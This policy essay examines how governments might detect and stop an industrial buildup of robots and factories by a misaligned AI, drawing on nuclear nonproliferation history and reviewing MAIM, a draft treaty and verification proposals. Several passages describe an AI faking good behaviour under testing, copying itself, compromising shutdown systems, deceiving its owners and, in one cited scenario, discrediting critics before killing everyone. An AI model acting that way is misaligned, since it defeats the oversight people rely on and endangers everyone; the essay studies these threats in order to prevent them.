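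The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two calculations to estimate how long the first doubling would take once robots could build robots. The first is based on American manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half the value of their factories and equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years, or one year or less if AI manages the work better. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of labour a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories takes money and time, which raises the estimate to about a year. Forethought's overall estimate is more cautious, at "a few years".

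After that, robots would get cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. If robots followed the pattern of the whole economy, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number. The table applies this to an initial 100,000 robots, slightly more than the number of humanoid robots produced when Forethought wrote. The first doubling takes one year, and the target is Lee's lower figure of 100 million.

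| Robots | Time since the start | Time left until 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | – | 5 years 4 months |
| 800,000 | 3 years | 2 years 4 months |
| 6.4 million | 4 years 6 months | 10 months |
| 51 million | 5 years 3 months | 6 weeks |

A government that became alarmed at 6.4 million robots, about a sixteenth of the target, would have ten months left. The United States needed about fourteen months to get South Korea to drop its reprocessing plant, even though South Korea was an ally that depended on it. Eight years of warning were not enough to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme.

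The table illustrates how compounding growth shortens the time available to intervene, and different assumptions could easily make it less alarming. If the first doubling took three years, every period would be three times as long. The last rows also require manufacturers to build factories within weeks, while complex factories now often take more than a year. But even with slower growth, most of the building would happen near the end, and the early years would look like an ordinary industrial boom.

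### What the robots are for

American analysts knew by 1984 that North Korea's reactor could make plutonium for bombs, but in 1989 they still thought it might have a peaceful purpose. They would have even less evidence of a robot factory's purpose, because its buildings, machines and products could be exactly the same whether the AI running it was loyal or waiting for a chance to take over.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that a sharp line between civil and military programmes helped efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI has no such line. They exaggerate how sharp the nuclear line was, since Iran spent two decades enriching uranium in a programme it called civilian. But the size of a nuclear plant is sometimes evidence of its purpose. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was much too small to fuel a power reactor and about the right size to make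 material for bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI might be chip factories with no paying customers, or mines and power stations that supplied only each other. Even that would be poor evidence if the AI could claim to be preparing for future demand.

To learn about the purpose of a buildup, developers can test the AI system behind it, study its internal workings and read records of what it has done. Nobody had an equivalent method with Pakistan or North Korea. Developers also have a reason to look, because an AI company does not want its systems to seize its factories, while Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb. If testing worked well, doubt about purpose would be a much smaller obstacle than in the nuclear cases.

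Testing might not work well against a system that knew about the tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that misaligned AI could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards. By the time anyone found out, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. Pakistan's nuclear programme similarly became harder to stop as the proof of it became overwhelming.

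South Korea offers a more hopeful precedent, because American officials could block its reprocessing plant without giving up much and without first determining what the plant was for. Similarly, a government could refuse to let AI systems run chip and robot factories without human staff, and it would not have to prove that any particular system was misaligned. Whether it would refuse depends on how much it would lose by doing so.

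### A builder that everyone wants to keep

The United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, but it never wanted the enrichment plant. Governments and companies would probably want an AI's factories, which could make them more reluctant to intervene than governments were in any of the nuclear cases. Forethought says cheap robot labour could end hunger and much disease, give everyone material comfort, and provide new weapons that rival states would compete to develop.

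In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, the US government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise as fast as possible, and the AI goes along because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". A few people object, but the AI discredits them. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. The scenario is fiction written as a forecast, so it is evidence only that a buildup could go ahead openly and with official approval. In such a case, the government would not need to detect the factories, because it would have ordered them.

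Rivalry between states could make a buildup harder to stop, because a government that halted its own factories might expect a rival to continue. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* criticises Karnofsky's account for leaving out such international politics. Rivalry could also help, since a government might watch its rival's AI systems more suspiciously than its own. Powerful states may also protect the builder, as they have protected allies from penalties under the nuclear treaty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI governance should guard against this weakness.

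One reason to expect a better result than with Pakistan is that the plant may be on the territory of the government that wants to stop it. Zia could refuse American inspectors because Pakistan was a sovereign state, but a company in Texas has to obey court orders and buys its electricity from a grid that the authorities can regulate. The government could therefore stop construction without military force. Only the host country has this advantage. Other governments would be watching a foreign plant, much as they did in the nuclear cases, and might have to threaten a nuclear-armed state to close it.

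The second is that an AI takeover would threaten every country. Most members of the nuclear treaty had no such stake in enforcing it. A shared danger should make cooperation easier, but only among governments that believe the danger is real.

The earlier model of a single strike shows how much depends on that belief. With its original numbers, a government should act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 50%. If an AI takeover would be a hundred times as bad as a rival's bomb, the loss, *L*, rises from 100 to 10,000 and the threshold falls to 0.5%, so a slight suspicion is enough to act on. But if shutting down the AI systems would also do a hundred times as much harm, because the economy and the armed forces run on them, *C* rises from 30 to 3,000 and the threshold returns to 50%. An official who accepts the higher *C* but regards human extinction as fantasy, and so keeps *L* at 100,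 will never find enough evidence to act.

### When the builder can hit back

North Korea's ability to shell Seoul did more than anything else to protect its reactor in 1994. Early in a buildup, AI systems would probably have no comparable deterrent. They would control some factories and computers, but people would still run the power supply and the armed forces. A government that wanted to stop them at that stage would face much less danger than President Clinton did.

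That could change in two ways. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters might acquire enough weapons and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The full scale of the threat could still be unclear then. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a later stage when AI produces its own chips, power and machines better without people than with them. By then, she writes, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over.

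Shutting down AI systems might hurt people even if the systems had no weapons, if hospitals, payments and food deliveries depended on them. Officials would then face something like the choice over Korea, but the danger of acting would be economic collapse rather than war. This is an inference, but the AI wouldn't need to plan any of it, because customers would create the dependence by buying a useful product.

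Early in a buildup, people could therefore close the factories fairly easily but would tend to see mainly their benefits. Later they might have good evidence of danger, but by then closing the factories could be ruinous. Iran's enrichment programme also became much harder to stop while governments argued about its purpose.

### No line to cross

Governments that put off action against Iran could at least debate enrichment percentages, and they had an agreed figure for how much uranium one bomb requires. No comparable measure exists for an industrial buildup by an AI.

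In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three milestones that might serve as thresholds. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can keep the work going without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to the production of chips, power and everything else AI runs on.

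Adequacy in production would be the natural threshold, because it is when AI systems could first keep themselves going. But Cotra points out that it will be hard to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand all its research to systems that could barely do it. Likewise, the only sure test of adequacy in production is to send everyone home and see whether the factories keep running, and no owner would do that while people still made the factories more productive. A government could use a cruder measure, such as the number of people still working in the chip and power industries, but that number would probably fall a little each year, and no single year's fall would look like an emergency.

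A violent incident might trigger a response when gradual change does not, and RAND ran four exercises in 2025 to see how American officials might respond to one. In these two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played members of the National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

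The participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan if they thought China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if they thought it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines, did not know which ones were most at risk, and had no plan ready. Many doubted that an effective response was possible once the agents had spread so widely.

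These games suggest that even a deadly attack may leave officials arguing about its cause, though the scenario was designed to be difficult and a game can't show what a real government would do. A peaceful buildup would be even harder to judge, because there would be no attack to investigate. Little of the planning that participants wanted seems to exist. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for such emergencies, finds extensive work on preventing AI from escaping human control but very little on what to do if it escapes.

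### What a shutdown would buy

The bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 left Iraq with the engineers and the political will to start again. A misaligned AI could be even harder to remove, because software is easy to copy. A government might close every robot factory in the country and miss a copy of the AI on rented servers abroad. Anyone who found the designs could also rebuild the factories faster than they were first built. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases an AI model openly, very little can prevent its spread.

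Hardware is more vulnerable, because only a few countries make the chips that the most advanced AI needs. A copy of the AI without enough chips could not do much. Destroying or closing a few chip factories could set a buildup back by years, as long as such factories still needed thousands of skilled people. Iran, by contrast, could make its own centrifuges and soon replaced those that Stuxnet broke.

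Delay could also be more useful against an AI than against a state. A few more years did not make Pakistan's leaders want the bomb less, but AI developers could use the time to find out what had gone wrong and train a safer system, or to decide which factories people should keep running themselves. They might also waste it by restarting the same system under commercial pressure, especially if the shutdown seemed to have worked. Iraq took advantage of similar false confidence after its reactor was bombed in 1981.

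### Who describes the buildup to officials

When Zia denied that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, the American ambassador had satellite photographs of it. In most of the nuclear cases, governments could check the builder's story against evidence that the builder did not control. Evidence of a buildup by a misaligned AI might be less independent, because officials would probably use AI systems, possibly including copies of the one under suspicion, to read the satellite images, audit the factories and summarise the results.

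Karnofsky describes how AI systems could exploit a company's trust by all appearing to earn money for it while using its servers for their own plans. A government would have little chance of discovering this by itself. According to Smith and colleagues, the government would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing, and most people with the skills to analyse an AI system work for private companies.

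Stuxnet is the best historical evidence that false readings can deceive people, since the operators at Natanz believed them. But the worm could not hide the broken machines from the IAEA's cameras. Officials watching an AI buildup would need similar checks that did not rely on the AI, such as electricity meters, customs records and people counting robots at the factories. They could use those checks to find out how much the AI systems had built, but not what the systems intended to do with it.

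## Proposals to settle in advance what detection of an AI buildup would trigger

Iklé asked in 1961 what would happen after detection, and several groups have tried to answer that question for AI in advance. Most of their proposals are about states racing to build powerful AI, each fearing that the winner will dominate the others. A misaligned AI that was building its own factories would differ from a rival state because it might gain nothing by giving in. But the same governments would have to stop it, and they would be watching many of the same data centres.

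### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate other states through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

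The rivals would escalate in steps. They would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling training runs for new models, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the builder a chance to back down.

The proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. The first state to achieve this might turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. It would also hand most of the work to systems that people barely supervised, which makes this a likely way to lose control of AI.

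This trigger would come usefully early for a misaligned AI's industrial buildup, because automated research needs only computers. Governments that acted at the research stage would not have to work out what a robot factory was for.

The threat itself would work less well against a misaligned AI than against a government. A government has a reason to comply because it can cancel its AI project and survive, but a misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down once they discovered it would have more reason to hide or hurry. MAIM could still help by making governments and companies afraid to do research that might produce such an AI.

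### The comparison with Iran

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics of the earlier paper, many of whom had objected that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable, such as certain retaliation. They answered that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because rivals act before the dangerous project is finished. They called MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

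Hendrycks and Khoja wrote this three months after American bombers hit Fordow, and later events support only part of the comparison. Iran still has no known bomb, and they ask only that MAIM delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

But they also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards inspections and negotiated limits. In Iran, the bombing ended inspections at the bombed sites, and a second war began eight months later. Gradual escalation did not make Iran back down either. It responded to the killing of Fakhrizadeh with a law requiring enrichment to 20%, and to the blackout at Natanz by enriching to 60%.

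An attack could destroy a data centre but leave a copy of the model intact elsewhere, much as Iran's missing uranium stockpile may have survived the loss of its centrifuges.

Iran was also a fairly weak target with no nuclear weapons. MAIM is meant mainly for the United States and China, which both have them, so North Korea in 1994 is probably a better guide to how willing either would be to strike the other.

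### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the victim of an attack could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. A determined government might put its computers underground. The attacker would take a serious risk for an uncertain delay, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would also be an extraordinary response to training a large model, which is currently a normal commercial activity.

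Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily buried, and that defending a project against sabotage would take much time and effort and make the builder less competitive. They expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. Today's data centres may be that hard to protect, but a builder that knows about the threat has time to prepare for it.

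RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected more to the danger of the threat in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they thought neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. They also thought that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

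Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well continue. Iklé made the same point about responses that only cancel a violator's gain. In the earlier notation for his argument, the penalty *S* is little more than the price of some wrecked data centres, while the gain *G* might be control of the world.

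Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a builder who carries on must spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. The second point is stronger, because a builder's purpose was hard to establish in nearly all the nuclear cases. But every data centre the builder moves underground for protection also lowers the chance that a later attack will succeed.

They also say that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since frightened governments might attack anyway. But a doctrine of preparing attacks could make a mistaken one more likely.

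Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that China would then launch attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

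Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one person's guesses. Delaney notes that the last two are connected, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side wins, so he wants better intelligence, continued investment, and dispersed, well-defended AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also rely on resilience and want to avoid slowing American progress.

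These measures could calm a race between states, but they might make a misaligned AI harder to stop. An AI system running in dozens of hardened sites could be difficult for even its own government to shut down. Delaney lists opposite measures for people who favour MAIM, such as building data centres in remote places and leaving security weak enough for rivals to see inside. They would give rivals more time to intervene but also make the models easier to steal.

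### A trigger that outsiders can see in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the line that triggers a response: the builder must have to cross it to reach its goal, others must be able to see it cross, and both sides must know where the line is. The other four concern the threat: the state making it must be able to carry it out and willing to do so, the threatened harm must outweigh the builder's gain, and the builder must weigh harm against gain when deciding what to do.

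MIRI thinks fully automated research is a poor trigger because it comes too late and is too hard to detect. Developers give AI a larger share of their research gradually, so a foreign government would have trouble telling when the research became fully automated. Once AI systems could do all the work, progress might be too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI also considers MAIM circular, because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell whether the rival has done anything to justify sabotage.

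Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that a vague threshold can also deter. The United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

A vague line may make a builder cautious, but it does not help other governments agree on when to act. Iran's history suggests that a precise line has limits too. Netanyahu's 2012 red line covered Iran's uranium but not its centrifuges, so it failed MIRI's test, which requires that the builder have no other way to reach its goal.

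MIRI suggests setting the trigger earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, and an AI that wanted to do without people would need both. But the trigger would have to come before the most useful systems exist, so governments would have to give up some of those systems' benefits because of a danger that nobody had yet seen.

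### What a treaty would do about a violation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, is the most detailed draft treaty. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored building.

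The draft also restricts research, because better methods would soon undermine a limit on computing. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. At that rate, a developer could train an equally able model within the limit about fifteen months after R1.

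A state suspected of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If its explanation did not satisfy the other states, the treaty's executive council could call an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could then demand that it surrender hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Member states would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression.

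Two of the draft's rules address weaknesses that the nuclear cases exposed. North Korea kept its reactor and used fuel when it left the NPT. Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips. Iran did not have to stop any centrifuges when it removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Under the draft, an owner would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not be reasonably sure that they were not doing forbidden work.

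The rule on doubt would also carry over best to a misaligned AI, because nobody would have to prove what the AI intended. The rule would work less well if developers had trained the AI before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new system than to check what an existing one is doing.

The draft is weakest on the decision to act. Inspections at short notice need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. Each would run its own intelligence effort, but that would not give inspectors access. The draft also says only that states "may" take Protective Actions. American presidents could have cut off aid to Pakistan throughout the 1980s and chose not to. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

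### Inspection without a response

Other writers have concentrated on how to detect a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images and electricity monitoring to data centre inspections and chips that report their own location. It leaves responses to violations for later research.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a medium rating. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low one, because no international body has the power to demand it. The easiest tools therefore have the least authority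 behind them. The study does not address what anyone would do with the results.

Inspection is not the main obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical visits to data centres as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws a lesson from Iran, where inspectors identified violations but the consequences took decades.

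Two proposals include a response. One of them, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), suggests that a developer that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the violations continued, it would lose its certification and some of its access to systems run by those who comply.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. He wants them to settle beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows, such as extra inspections or loss of access to each other's markets. He writes that the system "provides information, not a warning" if inspectors discover a secret run only after the model has been trained and copied.

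These penalties are mild enough for governments to impose, which is an advantage over air strikes. They would matter to a company that sells abroad. But a government that expected to win a decisive lead might accept them, and certification would matter to a misaligned AI only if it needed customers.

Even an agreement this modest could be hard to reach. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban while Washington wanted seven, and that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Inspecting data centres would reveal commercial and military secrets, so states would limit access. That would leave more doubt about cheating, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access.

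### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his term for AI in general. Six American companies signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

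On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

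Auditors, control standards and board reviews may help to detect a problem, but none of them triggers action. If an auditor discovered that AI systems were running a company's research with nobody in charge, the accord could not force the company to stop or the government to intervene, because it is not binding. The IAEA cannot close a plant either, but it can refer a state to the Security Council.

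A trigger would be easier to enforce here than in a treaty between rivals, because the companies are subject to American law and the government could shut down a data centre without attacking anyone. The control standards due in January could include such a trigger, for example by requiring a company to suspend any AI system whose work its staff can no longer check.
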